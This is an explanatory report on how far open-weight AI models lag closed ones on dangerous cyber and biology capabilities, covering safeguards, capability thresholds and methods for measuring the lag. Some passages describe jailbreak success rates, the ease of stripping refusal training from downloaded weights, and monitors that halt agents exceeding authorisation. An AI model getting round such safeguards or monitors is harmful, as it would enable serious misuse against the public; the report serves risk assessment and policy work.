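# How far open-weight AI models trail closed ones on dangerous capabilities, and how to forecast when they catch up

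## Closed models, open-weight models and dangerous capability thresholds

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls. The most capable models at any given time have usually been closed, and open-weight models of similar ability have followed some months later. This lag matters most for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or making a biological weapon. Nobody can police how people use a downloaded model, whereas the developer of a closed model can do so, at least to a degree.

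Three organizations do much of the work of measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, an independent research group, tracks the lag in general ability and cyber skills and collects its estimates under the heading *Open-weight models*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, has tested the cyber skills of leading models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was its first public analysis of the lag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce, compares American models with Chinese ones. In 2026 this is close to comparing closed models with open-weight ones, because the open-weight models that lead CAISI's rankings are Chinese.

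### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model handles text well, and running the model means doing arithmetic with them on whatever the user types. Anyone with a copy of the weights can therefore run the model, given enough computing power. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running such a model takes a good deal of specialised hardware, but cloud companies rent it out. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded that Chinese model from the public website Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers they controlled, without going through Z.ai.

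The developer of a closed model keeps its weights. Customers use the model through an app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send it requests. Every request passes through machines the developer controls, so the developer can step in at many points. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before it released its model GPT-6 Astra, describes several safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests about hacking. Automatic detectors called classifiers look for abuse as it happens, and OpenAI also searches for it afterwards. Accounts that seem risky get a model that refuses more. Separate monitors check the model's reasoning and actions, and halt a task that appears to go beyond what the user authorised. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI would give a limited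 set of organisations access some days before paying customers.

None of these safeguards is fully reliable. OpenAI tested Astra on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of them, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 59%. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards around half the time if they have ten attempts. But the developer of a closed model can look for the attack in its own records, fix the weakness for every user at once and ban the attacker's account. If the problem is serious enough, it can withdraw the model.

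CAISI separates system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that run alongside a model, from model-level safeguards, which developers train into the weights. Publishing the weights immediately removes the system-level safeguards. Anyone running a private copy would have to install and pay for equivalents voluntarily, which a person with bad intentions is unlikely to do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed to monitor the company's own training and testing at roughly 20% of what the monitored activity itself uses.

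Model-level safeguards come with the downloaded weights, but users can undo them. Developers train a model to refuse requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. AISI judges that refusal training is often easy to reverse for someone with access to the weights, and CAISI takes the same view of open-weight models in general, however well they resist jailbreak prompts. GLM-5.2 shows why resistance to prompts should be assessed separately from resistance to changes in the weights. It refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak attached, but never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits with no stated malicious purpose. CAISI treats all these figures as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse, because its testers used only prompts and did not modify the weights.

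A developer also cannot take a release back. It can delete the official download, but not the copies that other people have already made. If it learns six months later that the model is better at hacking than anyone had thought, it can publish a safer successor, but people who prefer the old version can keep using it. Licences do little to help. Moonshot's licence for an earlier Kimi model, for example, required businesses with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Terms like these work on companies that have lawyers, but criminals have no reason to follow them.

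There is still a good case for publishing weights. AISI notes that organisations can run an open-weight model without sending data to the provider and adapt it to their own work, and that researchers can collaborate on it freely. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is impossible without the weights. Open-weight models are also often cheap. At the prices their developers advertised in mid-2026, one long run of an AISI hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. AISI also values that no provider can change or retire a downloaded model, so people can depend on it when they build on it. The same permanence makes a dangerous model hard to deal with, and it seems unlikely that anyone could keep the benefit without the risk.

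### Dangerous capability thresholds

For most models the permanence hardly matters, because they can't do anything very dangerous. It starts to matter at some level of ability, and several developers have tried to specify that level in advance. A dangerous capability threshold is a stated level of hazardous ability at which a developer or government calls for stronger precautions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys such a model. A model at Critical could cause severe harm in a way that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI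 requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans to release the model.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It can find and exploit unknown flaws, of every level of severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". (Security researchers call an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about a zero-day exploit.)
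2. It can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, when all it has from a human is a general goal.

OpenAI had treated its models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical for Astra, which was then unfinished. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The evidence included results from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and from tests in which experts set Astra against a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. The browser attack could run commands on the underlying computer after a single file was opened.

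For biology, the nearest equivalent at Anthropic is a threshold about people with little training. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, a model crosses it if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it, where the weapon has serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic has a further threshold for novel weapons. To cross that one, a model would have to replace the rare expertise that now holds such weapons back, so that a well-funded team could do without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. (Anthropic suggests that there are hundreds of them.)

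These thresholds are described in words, and no test score settles whether a model has crossed one. With full access to Astra, OpenAI still needed more than three weeks of further work to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer. The descriptions also depend on a baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, is defined by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Companies also revise their thresholds, and OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would change its framework to suit more capable models. So a forecast of when open-weight models will cross a threshold needs a measurable substitute for it, and an argument that the substitute is a good one.

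Anthropic's policy also recommends that, at the biology threshold for people with little training, any leading developer should be able to make a convincing case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using its products or by stealing its weights. Publishing the weights gives everyone the access that a thief would gain. It is hard to see how an open-weight release above this threshold could satisfy the recommendation, unless the developer had kept the dangerous ability out of the weights. Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

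### From a closed model to a download

A closed model that crosses a dangerous capability threshold stays behind whatever safeguards its developer has built, but anyone can download an open-weight model that crosses it. Bengio and colleagues put the lag between the two at generally less than a year. For OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the lag is counted from Astra, the first closed model to cross it.

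The length of the gap between closed and open-weight models matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. AISI describes it as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to act before others get the same abilities without the same safeguards. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* used the phrase "defender's window" for much the same idea. An organisation that runs old software can repair much more of it in a year than in three months, so an error of a few months in the estimate is significant.

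Comparisons of closed and open-weight models often use the same dozen models. The earliest is o1-preview, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the open-weight model that made similar abilities available to anyone with the hardware to run it.

| Model | Developer | Type | First release | Weights available |
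|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Closed | September 2024 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Open-weight | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | August 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | November 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Closed | February 2026 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed | April 2026 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | April 2026 | – |
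| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Open-weight | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 13 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 14 August 2026 | Delayed; by 16 October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 3 September 2026 | – |

Some open-weight models are available to use before their weights are published, but a dangerous ability becomes free to download only when the weights are out. Z.ai let paying subscribers use GLM-5.2 three days before it published the weights, according to Dataconomy. With Kimi K3 the wait was eleven days. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together during part of that time and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were released. Until the weights were out, Kimi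 K3 was in practice a closed model, and Moonshot could still have monitored its users or cancelled the release.

GLM-5.3's lag is hard to interpret because it depends partly on Z.ai's release decision. Xu, in *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*, reported the launch on 14 August, but Z.ai delayed the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By 16 October, Epoch AI ranked it as the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index. Part of the time between those dates is due to the delay, so the same model would have had a different lag if Z.ai had decided otherwise.

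## Defining and calculating the lag

Two measures describe how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a given date. The lag is the time from when a closed model first reaches a level of ability to when an open-weight model first reaches it. On a graph of ability against time, with one line for each kind of model, the score gap is the vertical distance between the lines and the lag is the horizontal distance.

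Score gaps are easy to calculate but mean little outside their own scale. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model on 1 September 2026 was five points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and three on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Both are capability indices, which combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The ECI scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To convert points into months, one has to know how fast the best models are improving. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A seven-point gap would be six months of progress at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one.

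The lag and the score gap can also move separately. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. The best closed model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, had 157.7. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which has 159.4. The score gap grew from 6.1 points to 7.8, but the lag grew only by the three days that had passed, because a new closed model can't change the date on which earlier ones passed Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.2 had a short lag but a wide score gap. It scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

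### Backward-looking and forward-looking lags

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. If R1 matched o1-preview, the lag was 130 days, or 4.3 months. It is less clear whether to date that lag to September 2024 or January 2025.

The 4.3-month lag can apply to either September 2024 or January 2025, depending on the question. The forward-looking lag for September 2024 is how long open-weight models took to reach the level of the best closed model available then. The backward-looking lag for January 2025 is how much earlier closed models had reached the level of the best open-weight model available then.

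People preparing for a dangerous capability usually want the forward-looking lag, but nobody can know it until an open-weight model has caught up. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 with an ECI of 153.5. By 28 May 2026, no open-weight model in Epoch AI's table had scored higher, so the forward-looking lag for November was at least 6.3 months. A level that closed models have reached but no open-weight model has yet is an unclosed gap.

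Averaging only the gaps that have closed makes recent lags look too short. Suppose open-weight models match half of all closed leaders after three months and the other half after nine. Six months after a batch of closed releases, only the three-month gaps have closed, so the average would be three months instead of six. Statisticians have methods for including the gaps that are still open, which matter most in forecasting. A backward-looking lag doesn't have this problem, since every open-weight model can be compared with the closed models that came before it.

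Most published figures are therefore backward-looking, and by that convention the lag in January 2025 was 4.3 months. If the lag is stable, the backward-looking figure is also a good estimate of the forward-looking one. It is too short as a forecast if open-weight developers are falling further behind, and too long if they are catching up.

### How Epoch AI calculates its average

Epoch AI published its first lag estimate on the ECI in October 2025 and a second, by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, in May 2026. The calculation in Epoch AI's May estimate goes through the days from 1 January to 28 May 2026 one at a time:

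1. Find the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those available by that day.
2. Compare it with each model that had held the overall record up to then.
3. Find the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
4. Count the days from that date to the day in question.

Let *s*(*t*) be the latest date on which the record holder was not significantly better than the best open-weight model of day *t*. The lag on day *t* is *L*(*t*) = *t* − *s*(*t*), and the published estimate is the mean of *L*(*t*) over all 148 days.

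The main difficulty is deciding whether one model is "significantly better" than another, because an ECI is estimated from a limited set of benchmark results and would have been different with other benchmarks. To estimate how much the scores could vary, Edwards and Emberson used the bootstrap. They drew a new set of results at random from the real set, allowing the same result to come up more than once, and recalculated every model's ECI from that sample. Repeating this many times gave each model a spread of scores.

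Then they compared the models within each sample. This matters because much of the uncertainty seems to be shared by all the models. Kimi K2.6's interval runs from 148.4 to 159.3, about three points below its estimate and almost eight above it, and GPT-5.5's is lopsided in nearly the same way, as one would expect if changing the mix of benchmarks shifts the whole scale. A shift that raises both models by five points doesn't affect which is ahead, and comparing them within one sample cancels it out. Checking only whether the two published intervals overlap would produce far too many ties.

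The matching rule determines when an open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier closed one. Under Epoch AI's rule, the open-weight model must beat the closed one in at least 5% of the paired samples. With 1,000 samples, 50 wins would be enough, even if the closed model won the other 950.

Under this rule, the average lag was four months. According to Epoch AI, it would be six months if the open-weight model's best estimate had to be strictly higher than the closed model's. The average score gap was 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, closed models take nearly seven months to gain 8 points, which is closer to the six-month figure than the four-month one. Four months of progress at that rate is less than 5 points, and the 5% rule probably accounts for most of the rest of the gap.

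The October estimate averaged the lag over ECI levels instead of days. For each level that both kinds of model had reached, Epoch AI measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. The headline figure for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, or more exactly 3.5, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied within that period. It was zero from July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September, because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B counted as level with the closed leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

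The difference between the two estimates doesn't show that the lag grew by two weeks or a month. Four months is well inside October's interval. An average over days gives full weight to a long wait between open-weight releases, while an average over levels gives full weight to a big jump in ability, and it isn't obvious which should be longer. Epoch AI also recalculates old models' scores as new results come in. OpenAI's o3, for example, had an ECI of about 144 in October and 147 in May.

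The measured lag also depends on which groups are compared. On the same index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, never by less than four months and at one point by 14. This average is longer than either of the open-weight estimates, even though most of the best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. Llama 3.1-405B partly explains the difference, because its success counts for the open-weight group but not for the Chinese one.

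### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

Kimi K2.6 was the highest-scoring open-weight model in Epoch AI's May table, so it determines the lag for every day from 20 April to 28 May. Its score of 151.6 falls between those of the closed models GPT-5 (150.0, released on 7 August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November 2025).

The simplest way to calculate the lag is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as Kimi K2.6. That model, Gemini 3 Pro, came out 153 days earlier, so the lag was 5.0 months on the day Kimi K2.6 was released. A backward-looking lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 28 May it had reached 191 days, or 6.3 months.

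Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to score above 151.6, so the five-month lag stands. The lag can also be counted from the last closed leader that Kimi K2.6 clearly beat. That was GPT-5 Pro, released on 7 October 2025, which scored 150.2, slightly more than GPT-5. Counting from GPT-5 Pro gives a lag of 6.4 months on Kimi K2.6's release day. Mistakenly counting from GPT-5 would give 8.4 months.

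The 5% rule works in the other direction. Kimi K2.6 is less than two points below Gemini 3 Pro and may well score higher in at least 5% of paired samples. If so, it counts as having caught up, and the lag starts from the next closed model that was significantly better. GPT-5.2 (153.7, barely more than Gemini 3 Pro) and GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) came out on 11 December 2025. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both above 155, followed on 5 February 2026. The published intervals can't show which of these Kimi K2.6 ties with, since that depends on the paired samples, but starting from the February models instead of the December ones would shorten the lag by eight weeks.

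| Matching rule | Closed model that sets the date | Lag on 20 April 2026 (months) | Lag on 28 May 2026 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last closed leader with a lower score | GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| First closed model with at least the same score | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 5% rule, if Kimi K2.6 ties with Gemini 3 Pro but not with GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
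| 5% rule, if it also ties with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

The same scores and dates can therefore give a lag of anywhere from two and a half to nearly eight months, depending on the rule used and the day the lag is measured. Some of this variation is unavoidable, because closed models' scores rise in jumps and an open-weight model that scores between two of them matches no earlier closed model exactly.

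The tolerant 5% rule makes some allowance for luck in the closed leader's score. The leader at any time is the model with the highest score, and a model is more likely to hold the record if it was a little lucky on the benchmarks. If an open-weight model had to beat that score outright, part of the measured lag would be noise. But the rule counts an open-weight model as a match whenever the closed model can't be shown to be better. This is harder to show when scores are noisy, so a model with few benchmark results can "catch up" partly because nobody has tested it much. The rule behind the six-month figure is only moderately strict. It requires the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, which roughly means that it is more likely than not to be ahead. Requiring 95% confidence that it was ahead would give a longer lag still.

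The choice of rule depends on its use. A hospital that wants to patch its systems before a capability becomes free to download should care about the earliest plausible date, which is a reason to use the tolerant rule. A stricter rule should apply to claims that open-weight models have already caught up with a closed model.

Even the pairing of o1-preview with R1 depends on such choices. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag from the first public closed model with at least the same score on another scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and also put R1 130 days behind. But in Epoch AI's May table, R1 scores 139.9 and o1-preview 136.0. The first closed model above R1 in that table is the full version of o1, which developers could use from 17 December 2024, so the same rule gives R1 a lag of 34 days.

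### Which dates start and stop the clock

Every lag also needs a start date and an end date, and there can be several candidates for each. The closed developer finishes training, announces the model, may give a few organisations access, and then releases it to the public. The open-weight developer may offer its model through an app or API before it publishes the weights.

Epoch AI's table gives two dates for OpenAI's o3: its announcement on 20 December 2024 and its release on 16 April 2025. The first open-weight model with a higher score was Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026. The lag was 9.4 months from o3's release, or 13.2 months from its announcement. Counting from the announcement may overstate the lag, because the score comes from the version released in April, which OpenAI had nearly four months to improve.

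Dates of milestones inside a company are harder to get. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives two examples. OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, about seven months before it released the model, and it kept o1 secret for ten months. By Epoch AI's October rule, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 (with 125 points against 126) about 14 months after GPT-4's release, or about 21 months after its pretraining ended. The lag between o1-preview and R1 grows from 4.3 months to more than 14 if the ten months of secrecy are included.

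These longer figures are upper limits more than estimates. A model that has only finished pretraining can't yet do everything the released version can, and whatever OpenAI had ten months before o1-preview was probably weaker than what it released. Redwood Research also believes that companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training and testing them, mainly because of competition. The interval still mattered in the recent case of GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI first warned about the model's cyber ability almost four weeks before releasing it.

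A limited release falls between a model's completion and its public release. If the lag is meant to show how long defenders have to prepare, it should be measured from when they can use the closed model. A release to a few dozen organisations that maintain widely used software would let much of that preparation begin, but it would do little for a small company that has to wait for the public version. If the lag is meant to measure the technical gap between developers, it makes more sense to use the date each model was finished. Open-weight developers also have a finished model for some time before releasing it, so comparing a closed model's completion date with an open-weight model's release date would exaggerate the technical lead.

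Raschka measures the lag to the day an open model's weights are released, which is the date that matters for misuse. On his index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind by this measure. The lag would have been 84 days if he had used the date Moonshot launched the model on its own service. For GLM-5.3, the choice between Z.ai's launch date and the later release of the weights could change the lag by up to nine weeks.

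Some headlines give the lag on release day and others the lag today, which can cause confusion even when they use the same index and rule. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model on his index, and he put it 93 days behind. Both figures are correct, and they differ by the 29 days that had passed. An open-weight model's lag is always smallest on its release day. An average over days, such as Epoch AI's, also includes the time that passes after release.

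### Models missing from the data

A calculation based on public models leaves out unreleased closed models, which makes the lag look shorter. Suppose a company had an unreleased model at Kimi K2.6's level on 18 August 2025, three months before Gemini 3 Pro came out. Closed models would then have reached that level eight months before Kimi K2.6 did, but the lag measured from public models would still be five months. The measured lag is shorter than the true one by however long the ability stayed hidden. If the company never released the model, and no other closed developer released one as good, an open-weight model could be the first public model at that level and appear to have no lag.

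Epoch AI acknowledges that leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. It also leaves out models with too few public benchmark results to calculate an ECI, including some that were available to the public. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google offered through its app from 1 August 2025, has no score. It might have scored above 151.6, in which case Kimi K2.6's lag on release day would have been 8.6 months instead of 5.0.

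Missing open-weight models, by contrast, make the lag look longer. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out four days after Kimi K2.6 and had no ECI score in May. Under the simple rule, a score slightly above Kimi K2.6's would not have changed the lag, because Gemini 3 Pro would still have been the first closed model above it. DeepSeek V4 Pro would have had to score above 153.5 to shorten the lag.

The October estimate had a similar problem. Epoch AI warned then that the current gap probably looked larger than it was, because recent open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did not yet have scores and were likely to beat the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. The warning was sound, since a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in July 2025 scores 145.8 in the May 2026 table, above the 142.2 for that version of R1. But gpt-oss-120b did not beat R1, scoring 140.8.

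An open-weight model's missing score is usually temporary, because anyone can test the model once the weights are out. Outsiders can't test an unreleased closed model, and may never learn that it existed. A lag calculated from public dates is therefore more likely to understate than overstate how long closed developers have had an ability. Defenders don't necessarily get more time than the public lag, because they can't use a model that its developer keeps secret.

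## Choosing the tests, and why one model gets several lags

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag as much as the choice of matching rule. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and by early May there were three estimates of its lag behind the best closed models. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2026) estimated a lag of about three to six months. In its evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) took the benchmark results in DeepSeek's report to imply a lag of about two months, but found a lag of about eight months on its own tests.

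### Three figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's estimate is about reasoning. At its highest reasoning effort, V4 Pro did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When V4 Pro came out, GPT-5.2 was 4.4 months old and GPT-5.4 about two. That puts V4 Pro roughly two to four and a half months behind, which fits the lower half of DeepSeek's range. The upper half fits DeepSeek's results for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In the company's internal tests, V4 Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, also took the report to mean that V4 Pro matched closed models about half a year old.

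CAISI's figure of two months comes from the same report. DeepSeek's main table has scores for V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 21 benchmarks. V4 Pro is ahead on eight and less than two points behind on another eight. CAISI concluded that, on DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. CAISI's two months differs from DeepSeek's three to six mostly because CAISI counted "about as capable" as a match, while DeepSeek treated slightly lower scores as a sign that V4 Pro was still behind.

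The eight-month figure comes from a different set of benchmarks, CAISI's own. On those, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

This lag is between Chinese and American models, so a closed Chinese model could shorten it even if its weights were never released. The distinction makes little difference here because V4 Pro, which is open-weight, was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

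### CAISI's tests and its scale

CAISI reported V4 Pro's results on nine benchmarks in five domains. It describes two of the benchmarks as held out, meaning developers should not have been able to train on the questions.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
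| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
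| All | Combined score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 Pro trailed badly on three of the nine tests, scoring 14 to 17 points below Opus 4.6 and more than 30 below GPT-5.5 on each. In PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and its "semi-private" questions may have reached a few outside companies. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must hack into a system to find hidden text. V4 Pro did beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science.

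CAISI combines such results with item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. IRT estimates the ability of the people taking an exam and the difficulty of its questions together, so that a correct answer to a hard question is stronger evidence of ability than a correct answer to an easy one. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions, and uses the simplest version:

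*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that model *i* solves task *j*, θᵢ is the model's capability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI fits θ and δ to the whole record of successes and failures. The statistical model is called one-parameter because each task has only one parameter, its difficulty.

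The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that model *i* solves task *j* are *p*ᵢⱼ/(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ) = e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). For two models attempting the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to a factor of ten:

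odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points. Since 10^(460/400) is about 14, GPT-5.5 has roughly 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 61% chance. A 50% chance for V4 Pro corresponds to 93% for GPT-5.5, and 97% corresponds to 99.8%. Scores on whole benchmarks differ by less than the factor of 14 suggests, because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models nearly always solve with tasks that neither can solve.

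To convert points to months, CAISI plots the scores against release dates and fits a straight line through the models that set a record for each country. We can roughly estimate the statistical error in months from the models already mentioned. If GPT-5 is also near 800, the American record rose by 460 points in the eight and a half months to GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. The margin of 28 points on V4 Pro's score is then equivalent to about two weeks. That is too small to explain the difference between a lag of two months and one of eight, but the margin doesn't account for the choice of tests.

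That choice matters a lot here. CAISI gives each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Counting only the nine benchmarks in the table, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond would each carry a fifth of the total weight and each mathematics test a fifteenth. (The full calculation used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, so the actual weights may differ.)

The mathematics tests could not have contributed much anyway. GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100% on them, so a better model could barely outscore it. When two models both score near the maximum, the lag between them could be short or long.

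The one-parameter model also fits V4 Pro fairly poorly. It implies that Opus 4.6, which scores 199 points higher, has about three times V4 Pro's odds of success on every task, including the mathematics problems on which V4 Pro did better. A single capability score doesn't show that V4 Pro was close to the best closed models in some subjects and far behind in others. The sample of 35 models is also small by the standards of human testing, though a one-parameter model has less to estimate than more elaborate versions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of benchmarks, models and estimation methods, and found that the methods that can handle large benchmarks may rank models unreliably when there are few models or when their abilities are unevenly spread.

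### Criticism of CAISI's suite

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) traced the large difference in scores to the same three benchmarks and objected to each. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and used IRT to estimate the rest. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI scored the answers differently from the public leaderboard.

Brand and Lambert also argued that CAISI's setup was too simple to bring out what the models can do. CAISI let each model run commands in a loop until it had used a fixed budget of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Professional programmers, by contrast, use products such as Claude Code, and developers train their models to work in such products. They pointed out that an AI had already moved the Bun project from one programming language to another, changing about a million lines,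 when benchmarks suggested that such work was still out of reach. But a better setup might help closed models just as much, so this criticism doesn't establish that the true lag is shorter. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does.

CAISI responds to the suspicion of cherry-picking by saying that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them based on results. So it can't have added PortBench after noticing that V4 Pro did badly on it. But a suite chosen in advance can still put too much weight on what one group of models happens to be bad at, and committing to the benchmarks doesn't fix a score estimated from a subset.

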